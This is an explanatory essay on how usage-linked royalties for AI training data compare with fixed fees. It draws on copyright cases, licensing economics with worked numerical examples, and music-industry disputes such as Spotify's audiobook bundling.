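# Paying for AI training data by use, and what it does to developers' incentives

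## One-off fees and payment by use

AI models get their abilities from data, most of which was made by people other than the developer, the company that trains a model and sells or gives access to it. The developer can pay for this data in two ways. A fixed fee is one sum, or a few agreed sums, that doesn't depend on what the model later earns. A usage-linked royalty rises with the number of outputs the model produces or the revenue it brings in. Most payments for training data so far have been fixed fees. Payment by use is long established in music, where composers earn money from broadcasts and record sales, and much of the pressure for AI royalties comes from the music industry.

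The money goes to the rightsholder, meaning whoever owns the copyright in a work. This is often a publisher or record label rather than the writer or singer, who then receives royalties only if their contract provides for them.

The form of payment also affects the developer's later choices. A developer pays a fixed fee before anyone uses the model, so the fee doesn't influence what it does afterward. A royalty continues for as long as the model earns money, so the developer has a reason to reconsider which data it uses, how long it keeps the model running, and how much it discloses about either.

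### Following one song

Suppose a developer wants to train a music generator on a 1980s ballad. It first needs a copy, which it may license, buy, or scrape by having a program download it from a website. Engineers then make more copies as they store the file, clean it and convert it into numbers. Copyright in principle gives the rightsholder control over copying, so this is the earliest stage at which the rightsholder can ask for money, as a fee for each work copied.

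The next step is training, which sets the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. In outline, a program cuts the recording into short pieces, has the model predict each piece from the ones before it, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly more accurate. It repeats this across the whole collection. A licence could set a fee for each training run, so a developer that reused the ballad for a successor model would pay again.

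Running a trained model to produce results, such as a synth ballad a customer requests, is called inference. Under a per-output fee, the developer pays a fixed sum for each result. Results are easy to count because every request passes through the developer's servers, but the count doesn't show whose song earned the fee, since every recording in the training collection changed the model's weights slightly. Under a revenue share, the developer instead pays a percentage of its income from subscriptions, advertising or access sold to other companies.

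A news article can also earn money when a chatbot fetches it. Many chatbots look up documents when a user asks a question and write the answer from what they find. Engineers call this retrieval, or grounding, and a developer can pay for each fetch. A developer that pays per copy or per training run knows its data bill before the model has any customers. If it pays by output, retrieval or revenue, the bill grows with use and stops when use stops.

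Whether a work is absorbed into the weights or retrieved for an answer matters for nearly every scheme of payment by use. An absorbed work's influence is spread over the same weights that all the other works have shaped, so an engineer cannot delete it like a file, although a model sometimes memorises a passage so well that the right request brings it back almost intact. A retrieved work remains a separate document. The developer can log which article the system fetched, for which question and when, and can stop using it at any time. Paying per retrieval therefore requires little more than counting, while paying for absorbed works requires either a rough rule for dividing the money or an estimate of each work's influence.

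A case against Google shows that the use of articles in training can be harder to prove than their use in a chatbot's answers. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, complains that Google both trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. It is the first generative-AI case to reach the EU's highest court. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the court's press office describes training as automated processing of large volumes of text, and grounding as the collection of information from the web in real time. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Maciej Szpunar, the court's adviser on the case, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained on the articles, but presumed that the chatbot had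 used them to answer users' questions. The publisher could point to the chatbot's answers but had no comparable way to inspect the model's weights.

### The fixed-payment baseline

The largest fixed payment to date comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval in July 2026 to a $1.5 billion settlement covering more than 482,000 books, at about $3,000 a book. Authors or publishers had by then claimed about 91% of the titles. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected some class members' objection that the payout was too small.

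The payment compensates for how Anthropic acquired the books, not for training on them. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought the suit in 2024. In the summer of 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training chatbots on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Liability therefore attached only to the first step in the song's path, getting the copy.

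That is why the settlement gives authors no claim on Claude's earnings. The total depends on the number of books and a price per book, neither of which changes with use. Whether Claude earns nothing next year or ten times what it earns now, the payment for a given title would still be about $3,000. The underlying wrong was complete once Anthropic had the pirated files, and if training is lawful, Anthropic owes the authors nothing for each answer the model gives. Because the payment is a fixed sum, the objectors could argue only about its size.

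A flat price still has advantages. Every title earns the same, so nobody needs to audit Anthropic's accounts or work out whether a forgotten manual shaped Claude more than a bestseller did.

### Three ways of paying by use

The simplest alternative is a contract between one developer and one rightsholder that sets a revenue share, a per-output fee, or a mix of the two with a guaranteed minimum. The parties choose what to count and who may check the count. Such deals suit a large label or news publisher, but a single songwriter's catalogue is too small to justify the legal fees.

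Collective pools deal with that problem of size. A body acting for many rightsholders sells one collective licence covering all their works, gathers the payments into a royalty pool, and divides the pool by its own rules. GEMA, which licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers in Germany, has published a tariff of this sort for generative AI. A legislature can also impose a levy, a payment required by law. The money moves much as it does under a collective licence, but rightsholders cannot refuse permission.

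Attribution-based schemes estimate how much each training work contributed to a given output and divide the payment according to those estimates. If the method is sound, a synth ballad in the training data earns more when customers ask for synth ballads than when they ask for marching bands.

A single scheme can use all of these families, because a contract fixes how much a developer owes, a pool collects the payments, and attribution is used to decide who receives what.

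### What rightsholders can refuse

A developer has little reason to pay royalties for material it can lawfully use for free. A rightsholder's bargaining power therefore depends on which steps in the developer's use of a song require permission, and courts are still deciding that as of December 2026.

In the United States the question is fair use, the doctrine under which some unlicensed copying is lawful. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. The Third Circuit was the first appeals court to apply the doctrine to AI training, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, decided on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that ROSS, a legal-research start-up, had not made fair use of 2,243 headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Headnotes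 are short editorial summaries of the points of law in a judgment. ROSS's contractors had turned them into questions for about 25,000 training memos, which taught its search engine to find relevant passages in court opinions.

ROSS's customers never saw a headnote, only the text of public judgments. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), its fair use defence still failed because the court considered the purpose of the product, not just the training step. Westlaw and ROSS both used headnotes to help lawyers find law, and ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw. ROSS could also have written its questions from some ten million free judicial opinions. It used the headnotes because they were quicker, and the court responded that "ease is not a justification for copying".

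It is unclear how much this helps novelists or composers. ROSS's system did not generate new text, and the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Copyright lawyers still expect pending AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The most important of those cases concerns OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It combines about a dozen suits, including those of the Authors Guild and The New York Times, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and on 6 November he allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft argue that the models learn from works and do not reproduce them. The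 publishers answer that the companies copied works without a licence in order to make products that compete with the originals. Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. At Anthropic's price per book, that many works would cost about $32 billion. That rate is unlikely to apply to news articles, but the figure gives an idea of what a defeat might cost and why a developer might prefer to sign licences before the ruling.

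The European Union's 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 4 allows anyone to copy "lawfully accessible works" for that purpose unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right, which for works online can mean a machine-readable notice. Where this exception covers AI training, opting out in this way gives European rightsholders a permission they can sell to developers.

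Szpunar's opinion matters most for royalties on the question of whether the exception covers training. He advised the court that Like Company's questions about training were inadmissible, but he answered them anyway, warning that his views on such hypothetical matters were sometimes provisional. In his analysis, training does involve copying, but his argument tends towards exempting it, because he found no conflict with the normal exploitation of the works and no unreasonable prejudice to rightsholders. On retrieval he leaned the other way, advising that a chatbot's real-time reuse of press articles can, in certain circumstances, infringe publishers' rights. If the judges agree, a European publisher that has not opted out will have a stronger claim to payment per retrieval than to payment for training. The opinion does not bind them, as EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May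 Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026) notes, and the case was still before them in mid-November.

A right to refuse gives a publisher bargaining power only to the extent that refusing would hurt the developer. Schrepel (2026) objects in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar's opinion assumes publishers can bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can. The objection seems serious, because one small publisher's opt-out removes very little from a collection of millions of works, and the developer can do without it.

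Rightsholders can draw their best arguments from GEMA's two victories in Munich. In November 2025 it won against OpenAI over song lyrics. In July 2026 the same court ruled largely in its favour against Suno, a US company whose model generates music, over six songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The court found four infringements, listed in The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026): copying for training in the United States, copying through memorisation in the model, offering the model to the public, and the outputs themselves. Suno had also scraped the songs from YouTube by getting round its download restrictions, so it lacked lawful access to them. On memorisation, the judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores a song imperfectly. Their reasoning contradicted an earlier British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency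 Getty.

For payment by use, the findings on memorisation and on offering the model matter more than the finding on training. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic's wrongdoing ended with the download. But if the weights contain a copy, and each offer of the model to the public is a further use of that copy, the rightsholder's claim lasts as long as the model stays in service, and a royalty can settle that kind of claim. This reasoning applies only to works the model has memorised, though, and six famous songs are more likely to have been memorised than an obscure album track.

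*KI-Urteil* (2026), the most recent account of both cases, reports that on 31 July 2026 the Suno ruling was not yet legally binding, the OpenAI ruling was under appeal, and the amount of any damages from Suno was undecided. The court had also ordered Suno to disclose information about its profits from the songs, which would be useful to anyone negotiating a revenue share.

### What a developer might do differently

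Payment by use could change a developer's behaviour in three areas. One is how it chooses and records data. A developer would pay royalties on a work for as long as the model earns money, so it may drop works that add little or turn to free substitutes, as ROSS could have done with its ten million judicial opinions. It also has to decide whether to keep provenance records, which show where data came from and on what terms. Without them nobody can calculate who is owed what, but they can also be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

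Payment by use can also affect how long a model stays in service. After a fixed fee, running the model for another year adds no data costs. A royalty must be paid every year the model is used, which may hasten model retirement, the withdrawal of a model from service whether or not the developer keeps the weights. Much depends on what the developer would owe for the successor. A licence can also require retirement, as in a 2025 deal in which Suno agreed to withdraw its older models once licensed ones arrived. A developer might also try distillation, training a new model on the outputs of the old one, and argue that the new model was never trained on the licensed songs.

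The last is disclosure. The developer knows how many outputs it sold, what it earned and what it trained on, while the rightsholder, like the Hungarian publisher in the Luxembourg case, may not even know whether its work is in the model. A royalty depends on numbers that the developer holds, and the developer pays less when they are low.

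## How the payment formula affects prices and use

A developer decides how much to sell by comparing the revenue from one more output with the cost of producing it. A payment for training data affects that comparison only if it grows with outputs or revenue. Economists reached the same conclusion decades ago about patents, whose owners face the same choice between a lump sum and a royalty.

### Four formulas in one market

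Let Q be the number of outputs a developer sells, P the price of each, and c the serving cost, meaning the computing cost of producing one more output. Before any payment for data, the developer's profit is (P − c)Q. Each formula changes that profit in a different way:

- With a fixed fee F, profit is (P − c)Q − F.
- With a per-output fee r, profit is (P − c − r)Q.
- With a revenue share s, profit is (1 − s)PQ − cQ.
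- With a revenue share and a minimum of m per output, profit is PQ − cQ minus either sPQ or mQ, whichever is larger.

Suppose a music generator faces the demand P = 10 − Q, where Q might be thousands of songs and P the price in dollars, and each output costs 2 to serve. To sell one more output, the developer has to lower the price for every customer, so the extra revenue is only about 10 − 2Q. Expanding is profitable until that figure falls to the serving cost of 2, at Q = 4. The price is then 6 and the profit is 16.

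A fixed fee doesn't change this calculation, because the developer owes F however many outputs it sells. A per-output fee of 2 raises the cost of each output from 2 to 4. The developer now sells Q = 3 at a price of 7, the rightsholder receives 6, and the developer keeps 9. Under a 30% revenue share, the developer keeps 70% of any extra revenue but still pays the whole serving cost, so it sells up to the point where 0.7(10 − 2Q) = 2, or Q ≈ 3.57. The table also shows consumer surplus, the total value buyers place on the outputs minus what they pay.

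| Formula | Outputs sold | Price | Rightsholder receives | Developer keeps | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 4 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Fixed fee of 6.89 | 4 | 6 | 6.89 | 9.11 | 8 |
| Per-output fee of 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 30% revenue share | 3.57 | 6.43 | 6.89 | 8.93 | 6.38 |
| 30% share, minimum of 2 per output | 3.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 8.89 | 5.56 |

The rightsholder earns the same from the fixed fee in the table as from the revenue share, but the developer and its customers do better under the fixed fee. If everyone knew demand in advance, nobody would have a reason to prefer the revenue share.

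The economist Kenneth Arrow described the underlying problem in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), using the example of a competitive industry in which an invention lowers the unit cost from c to c′. If the inventor charges a royalty of r per unit, the price settles at c′ + r, so people buy less than they would at a price of c′. Passing on information costs little, so any charge for using it leads to too little use, but without a charge the inventor earns nothing from it. The royalty cannot exceed the saving, c − c′, because firms can always go back to the old method. Similarly, an AI developer can switch to free training data when it is nearly as good as the paid data.

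Kamien and Tauman (1986), in *Fees Versus Royalties and the Private Value of a Patent*, found that in an industry with a few competing producers, a fixed fee is better than a royalty for both the inventor and consumers. But Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *How to License Intangible Property*, point out that when licensees compete, a licence's value to one firm depends on how many rivals hold one, and the seller will typically do too little to spread the innovation. A fixed fee may therefore leave each licensee's output unchanged while the seller grants too few licences.

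### Revenue shares and the cost of serving

The example above makes the per-output fee look slightly better than it is, because the fee raises less money than the 30% share. A share of about 26% would raise 6, the same as the fee of 2. Under that share, the developer would sell 3.65 outputs and keep 9.88, compared with 3 outputs and 9 under the fee.

Revenue shares do less damage than per-output fees because a developer paying a share s of its revenue behaves as if its serving cost had risen from c to c/(1 − s). With a 30% share, a serving cost of 2 effectively rises to 2.86, and a serving cost of 0.2 rises by less than 0.09. With no serving cost there is no rise, because the price that maximizes revenue also maximizes the developer's 70% of it. In the example, a developer with free serving would sell 5 outputs at a price of 5 with or without a revenue share, but a per-output fee of 2 would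 raise its price to 6.

Llobet and Padilla (2015), in *The Optimal Scope of the Royalty Base in Patent Licensing*, prove a more general result for a licensor who can set the rate alone. If buyers become more sensitive to price as the price rises, the licensor earns more from its best revenue share than from its best per-unit fee, and the final price is lower. The music generator fits this case. The rightsholder's most profitable per-output fee is 4, which earns it 8 and leads to a price of 8. Its most profitable revenue share is 60%, which earns it 11.25 and leads to a price of 7.5. The developer, however, keeps 4 under the fee and only 2.5 under the share. Labels with strong bargaining power should therefore ask for a percentage, and developers who cannot avoid a royalty should push for a fixed fee per output.

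This advantage depends on conditions that an AI market may not meet. If a given percentage rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage, whatever the starting price, the licensor's best revenue share and best per-output fee lead to the same price. Competition matters more, because a revenue share raises prices only a little when much of it comes out of the developer's margin, and developers that compete fiercely have little margin. If competition held the price of an output at the serving cost of 2, a 30% share would raise it to 2.86, exactly as a per-output fee of 0.86 would, and customers would pay the whole increase. Serving costs are also much higher for AI than for most software, because every output uses chip time. The same percentage share would probably distort prices more for a video generator, which needs a lot of computing for each clip, than for a chatbot giving short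 answers.

A share of profit would avoid the problem. A payment of 43% of the generator's profit raises 6.89 and leaves output at 4, because the output that maximises profit also maximises the 57% the developer keeps. *Equivalence between fixed fee and ad valorem profit royalty* (Colombo, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows that an outside licensor can earn the same from a profit share as from a fixed fee. This no longer holds if the licensor competes with its licensee, as a record label with its own music generator would, because the label then has a stake in its rival's profit as well as its own. Accounting is probably the greater obstacle for AI, because profit is much easier to understate than revenue. A developer that spends everything it earns on its next model may report no profit for years, and the parties would have to agree which costs count.

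### Free tiers and the minimum per output

Many AI services give some outputs away, so a share of income pays rights holders nothing for those outputs. GEMA's tariff for generative AI therefore combines a 30% share with a minimum payment per output.

Where every customer pays, a minimum payment per output can hurt everyone. In the example, the developer owes 30% of the price or 2, whichever is greater, and the two are equal at a price of 6.67. The developer does best by charging exactly that price. The rightsholder then receives a total of 6.67, compared with 6.89 without the minimum, because the higher payment per output does not make up for the lost sales.

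A minimum payment per output can discourage developers from offering free use. Suppose a free output costs one cent to serve and brings in, on average, three cents of later subscription income, because some free users eventually pay. Under a 30% revenue share, the developer gains 1.1 cents on each free output and has reason to offer more. If it must also pay a minimum of two cents for every free output, it loses 0.9 cents on each. It might then cap free use, or serve free users with a model that was not trained on the licensed works.

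The minimum's effect depends largely on whether the contract applies it to each output or to the total. A service with $1 million in monthly revenue owes $300,000 at 30%. If the minimum applies to the total, at two cents per output, it raises the bill only above 15 million outputs a month. Below that, free outputs add nothing. If the minimum applies to each output, every free song costs the service two cents, starting with the first. A minimum on the total mostly affects services with huge free audiences and few subscribers, which are the services most likely to replace paid music without earning much themselves.

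### Royalty stacking

A developer usually needs more than one licence. Training on a song, for example, may require permission from both the owner of the composition and the owner of the recording. When owners set their royalties separately, the total ends up higher than a single owner of all the rights would choose, a problem called royalty stacking. It happens because an owner that raises its rate keeps all the extra money per output, while the other owners share the loss from lower sales.

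Sales can fall sharply when several owners set their fees independently. In the example, a single owner would charge 4 per output, and the developer would sell 2 outputs. Two owners acting independently would each charge 2.67, for a total of 5.33, and the developer would sell only 1.33 outputs. With nine owners, sales fall to 0.4 and the price reaches 9.60. The nine owners together collect 2.88, compared with 8 for a single owner, so the owners lose too.

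Revenue shares also stack, but less severely, as Llobet and Padilla found. Two owners who set percentages independently reduce the generator's sales from 2.5 to about 2.08. Nine owners reduce sales to 1.1 and together collect about 7.3. When an owner raises its percentage, the developer sells less and has less revenue to share, so the owner has more reason to keep its percentage down. Fixed fees do not affect output, however many there are, unless their sum exceeds what the product earns, in which case the developer does not offer it.

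These calculations assume that the developer needs every licence, as a phone maker needs every patent that a technical standard requires. That assumption fits the two rights in one recording much better than it fits two different songs. A music generator can do without any particular ballad, so the owners of different songs compete, which lowers their rates. The same two economists doubt that stacking is as serious in patent markets as its critics believe. In *Royalty Stacking and Validity Challenges* they argue that owners of weak patents have to keep their rates low, or the producer will challenge them in court. A challenge is more worthwhile when the total royalty is low, so owners of strong patents have a reason to moderate their own demands and thereby put pressure on owners of weak ones. The effect is smaller when all the patents are weak. Claims over AI training in the United States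 may be closer to that case, because they largely depend on the same unresolved question of fair use.

Stacking still gives a developer a reason, besides saving legal fees, to prefer one collective licence to many separate contracts.

### Who bears the risk

Patent owners rarely rely on fixed fees alone, which is odd if such fees are so efficient. Llobet and Padilla cite a sample of 278 licensing contracts in which 225 included royalties, only nine of them charged per unit sold. Hernández-Murillo and Llobet (2004), in *Patent Licensing Revisited*, cite an older survey in which 46% of licences combined a royalty with a fee, 36% used a royalty alone and 13% a fixed fee alone. Deals for AI data, by contrast, mostly use fixed fees. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists 73 transactions, of which only six mention a revenue share. *The Economics of AI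 Training Data* (2025) likewise finds fixed fees for time-limited access dominant in large deals. It also records prices per unit, such as €0.30 to €2.00 for a music track, but these count as fixed fees here because the units are works supplied, not outputs sold.

Uncertainty is the usual explanation for royalties in patent licences, and the music generator can illustrate it. Suppose the parties expect demand to be P = 10 − Q when they sign, but it turns out to be either weak, at P = 6 − Q, or strong, at P = 14 − Q.

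| Formula | Rightsholder, weak demand | Rightsholder, strong demand | Developer, weak demand | Developer, strong demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee of 6.89 | 6.89 | 6.89 | −2.89 | 29.11 |
| Per-output fee of 2 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 25.00 |
| 30% revenue share | 2.09 | 14.09 | 1.73 | 21.73 |
| 30% share, minimum of 2 per output | 2.00 | 14.09 | 1.00 | 21.73 |

With a fixed fee, the developer carries all the risk, and the rightsholder gets nothing extra if the model succeeds. The revenue share spreads good and bad outcomes most evenly between them. The minimum per output doesn't guarantee the rightsholder any income. When demand is weak, the rightsholder collects slightly less than under the plain revenue share, because the developer sells fewer outputs. A rightsholder that wants a secure income needs a guaranteed sum that doesn't depend on sales.

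A songwriter living on a small catalogue might reasonably prefer the certain 6.89 to a gamble, while a large label with many licensees can take the risk. According to work on patent contracts that Llobet and Padilla review, a revenue share combined with a fixed fee divides risk better than per-unit royalties when demand is uncertain, but the ranking is much less clear when production costs are uncertain. AI developers face both kinds of uncertainty. A revenue share doesn't adjust for an unexpected rise in serving costs, so the developer has to absorb it.

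The parties may also disagree about what the data is worth. Arrow noted that a buyer cannot judge a piece of information until it has it, and by then it has no need to pay. Similarly, a developer often learns how much a catalogue improves a model only by training on it. A royalty lets the parties postpone the valuation until customers have shown how much they value the model, although customers judge the whole model and not the catalogue. A royalty also requires the rightsholder to keep checking the developer's figures. *Converting Royalty Payment Structures for Patent Licenses* lists avoiding this monitoring as an advantage of a lump sum.

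The choice of formula matters most to entrants. A start-up that faces the weak demand in the table earns 4 before paying for data, so it cannot afford a fixed fee of 6.89, while a 30% share would leave it with 1.73. The fixed fees that large publishers negotiate can be far more than a small firm can pay. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* gives the example of News Corp, which agreed to roughly $250 million over five years. An established developer can spread such a fee over hundreds of millions of users.

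A rightsholder could quote start-ups a lower fee, but it would have to guess who can pay what. Hernández-Murillo and Llobet studied a patent owner that cannot see how useful its invention is to each firm. The owner does best by offering a menu, from which the firms that gain most from the invention choose a high flat fee with a low percentage and the others choose a low flat fee with a high percentage. More firms get a licence than under a single flat fee, but the percentages raise prices, and society is often worse off overall. A minimum fee per output removes part of the benefit for AI start-ups, because many of them begin by giving their product away.

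### When one company sells both the works and the AI's output

The royalties discussed so far raise the price of AI output or leave it unchanged, and a higher price should, if anything, send customers back to human work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how paying creators can instead shift customers toward AI. It models a platform that sells creators' works and also offers an AI trained on them, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do with photographs. The payment rule in the model comes from Shutterstock's Contributor Fund, which shares AI revenue with contributors.

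The set-up is a version of Harold Hotelling's classic economic model, in which customers with different tastes are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. A weaker creator is at one end, and a stronger one, whose work is higher quality, is at the other. A customer who buys from a creator loses satisfaction in proportion to the distance between them, because the work does not quite match the customer's taste. The AI, once trained on both creators' work, matches every taste exactly. Its quality is a base level plus the average of the two creators' qualities. The platform sets a single price for all creators' works and a separate price for AI output.

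Creators receive a fixed share of the revenue from their own sales, and each bears a cost to stay on the platform. A creator who leaves takes her works and training data with her. If the platform does not compensate creators for training, they must allow it as a condition of being on the platform, and the platform keeps all the AI revenue. If it does compensate them, they may opt out of training, and the platform divides the same percentage of AI revenue equally among those who contribute.

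Without compensation, the weaker creator leaves if her sales no longer cover her costs, and the AI becomes worse and harder to use. The platform therefore keeps the price of human works low enough for her to sell just enough to stay. With compensation, her share of AI revenue covers her costs even if she sells nothing, so the platform can raise the price of human works and steer buyers towards the AI without losing her data.

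Luo and colleagues illustrate their results with creators of quality 0.7 and 0.4, a 30% share for creators, and an AI whose quality is zero before it trains on their works. Entering those values in their formulas, with the cost of staying set to half the maximum they allow, gives the following outcomes.

| | Before AI | AI, no compensation | AI, with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of the weaker creator | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
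| Customers of the stronger creator | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Customers of the AI | none | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Price of creators' works | 0.275 | 0.351 | 0.625 |
| Price of AI output | none | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Weaker creator's net income | 0.005 | 0 | 0.071 |
| Stronger creator's net income | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.081 |
| Platform's profit | 0.106 | 0.429 | 0.389 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.003 |
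| Total surplus | 0.235 | 0.519 | 0.544 |

Compensation makes both creators better off even though their sales fall sharply. Total surplus, everyone's gains combined, rises because more customers get something that fits their taste. But customers lose nearly all their gains from buying, because the platform charges AI users the full value they place on the AI's output and charges everyone else more for human works. The AI is as good and costs the same with or without compensation, so the additional shift from human works to AI comes entirely from the higher price of human works.

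The gap grows as the AI improves. Without compensation, the platform raises the AI price and keeps human sales unchanged, because it still needs the weaker creator. With compensation, human sales shrink until the AI serves the whole market. When creators' costs are low, as in the table, the platform earns more by preserving their sales and keeping the AI revenue, so it would share that revenue only if the law required it.

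The result depends above all on one company setting both prices. Suno and OpenAI do not set the price of a ballad or a newspaper subscription, so they cannot raise it to move customers to their AI products. If they had to pay a royalty, the earlier example would apply better, and their own prices would rise or stay the same. A streaming service that sold AI songs beside human recordings would be much closer to the economic model. That model also has no serving costs, which is why a 30% share of AI revenue leaves the AI price unchanged.

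The creators' power to leave matters almost as much. Luo and colleagues assume that the platform loses a creator's data when she leaves, and they acknowledge that this fits licences that expire or creators who keep producing new work. If the platform holds permanent rights to old works, it has less reason to protect her sales, and an unpaid creator can lose her customers as well. The model also has only two creators, which makes each indispensable, so the restraint that protects unpaid creators is probably weaker on a real platform with many creators.

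In the paper's extensions, the displacement still occurs if customers must make a moderate effort to get what they want from the AI, but not if the effort is high enough to make human works attractive again. It also occurs if the platform divides the money according to how much each creator's work improves the AI, though a creator whose work adds very little may then earn too little to stay. With an equal split, she can stay even if her work adds almost nothing, provided the stronger creator's quality is at least about 1.4 times hers.

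Neither creator can choose how good her work is or how much of it to make, so the model cannot show whether compensation would keep new work coming. Keinan's model lets creators choose both the quality of their work and whether to share it with the platform's AI. According to *Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure* (2026), Keinan finds that a suitable revenue share can lead every creator to share voluntarily, and draws a link to the prisoner's dilemma, in which people who each act in their own interest all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

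## What music services did when royalties followed use

The calculations so far assume that both sides can see how much the developer sells and earns. In practice, the company that owes a royalty usually does the counting, and it also decides which products to sell together. Music businesses have paid by use for more than a century, and their disputes suggest what happens when the bill depends on the payer's own figures.

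### How a song earns money

A recorded song carries two copyrights. The songwriter and a publisher usually share the one in the composition, and a record label usually owns the one in the recording. The composition earns a performance royalty when a bar, radio station or streaming service plays it, and a mechanical royalty when somebody copies it. The word "mechanical" dates from the piano roll. A 1909 US law let anyone make mechanical copies of a song for two cents each without asking, once the composer had allowed one such copy. The price stayed at two cents until 1978, and by then inflation had removed most of its value.

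A bar owner cannot negotiate with every composer whose songs the pianist might play. Performance societies such as ASCAP, which composers and publishers founded in New York in 1914, therefore sell a blanket licence, which allows unlimited use of every song the society represents. Playing one more song costs nothing extra. The society divides the money among its members based on logs and samples of what licensees played.

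Streaming services need both performance and mechanical rights to the composition. In the United States, the law gives them a compulsory blanket licence for mechanical rights, so publishers without a direct deal cannot refuse. Services report their streams to the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that collects the royalties and passes them on. The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, sets the rates for five years at a time. Record labels are not bound by a compulsory licence and negotiate their own terms with each service.

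Services generally divide each month's royalty pool pro rata, meaning a song's share of the pool equals its share of all plays. Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each and $14 of the $20 goes into the pool. One plays 100 jazz tracks and the other plays 900 dance tracks. The jazz musicians receive $1.40 and the dance producers $12.60, although half the money came from the jazz fan. No stream has a fixed price, and if everyone listened twice as much, each play would earn half as much.

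### Greater-of rates

A share of revenue pays little when a service cuts its price or gives music away. Under the US formula for mechanical royalties, services therefore pay the highest of several calculations, known as greater-of rates. Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want to* (2026) gives the current version for a standard paid plan. The service owes either 15.3% of its revenue or 26.2% of what it pays record labels, capped at $1.10 per subscriber, whichever is higher. That amount covers both performance and mechanical royalties. The mechanical royalty is what remains after subtracting the service's payments for performance rights, and it cannot fall below 60 cents per subscriber.

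If a subscriber pays $10.99 and the labels receive $5.70 of it, the revenue calculation gives $1.68 and the label-payment calculation reaches its $1.10 cap, so the service owes the higher amount, $1.68. If the service then cuts its price to $6 to win customers, its contracts may still guarantee the labels $4. In that case the revenue calculation falls to 92 cents, while 26.2% of the label payment is $1.05, so the service owes $1.05. If performance rights take 60 cents of that, 45 cents remain, and the floor raises the mechanical royalty to 60 cents.

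Songwriters therefore lose less from a price cut than they would under a plain percentage, but the formula protects them much less if the service changes how much of its revenue counts as music revenue.

### Spotify's audiobook bundle

In November 2023 Spotify added 15 hours of audiobook listening a month to Premium, its main paid plan. The following March it began selling a separate audiobook plan for $9.99 a month and started reporting Premium as a bundle of music and audiobooks. A service that sells a bundle divides the price among the components in proportion to what each costs alone, and counts only music's share as music revenue. With music at $10.99 and audiobooks at $9.99, music's share was 52%, so Spotify could calculate songwriters' royalties on about $5.76 of each $10.99 instead of the full price. At a royalty rate of 15.3%, that lowers the royalty from $1.68 to 88 cents.

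The MLC sued Spotify in May 2024, complaining that it had cut the royalty base by almost 50% although nothing else about Premium had changed (Fortune, 2024). Royalties appear to have fallen less than the base. Danielle Aguirre of the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), the US publishers' trade body, said in June 2026 that bundling by Spotify and then Amazon had cut the royalties the two companies pay by about 30%, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US music publishing revenues hit $7.3B in 2025, NMPA reveals*. The drop may have been smaller partly because the bundle formula still includes a comparison with 24.5% of label payments and a floor of 33 cents per active subscriber.

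Spotify could do this because the royalty base depends on prices it sets itself. Its price for the audiobook plan lowers the royalty even if nobody buys the plan. If that plan cost $14.95, music's share of Premium would fall to 42%, and at $7.95 it would rise to 58%.

The agreed definition of a bundle did not prevent this. Spotify (2026) told the court that all the major services and publishers had negotiated the rules, which define a bundle as a music subscription combined with another product of "more than token value". In January 2025 Judge Analisa Torres in New York dismissed the MLC's suit. The trade news site CMU reported her finding that the definition did not require services to charge more or customers to believe they were getting more. The publishers had accepted wording that a service could satisfy by adding a feature to an existing plan.

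Torres later allowed the MLC to try a narrower argument, and in October 2025 it filed a new complaint about the value Spotify assigns to audiobooks. The complaint's central allegation is that Spotify manipulated the audiobook price to reduce royalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spotify Faces Refreshed Suit Over Royalty Math After Bundle Win* (2025). Spotify points to rival audiobook plans at similar or higher prices. It also argues that using the price of even the cheapest plan the MLC cited, $7.95, would raise royalties only slightly (Boles, 2026, *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says*). In the simplified example above, that price raises the calculated revenue from 88 to 98 cents.

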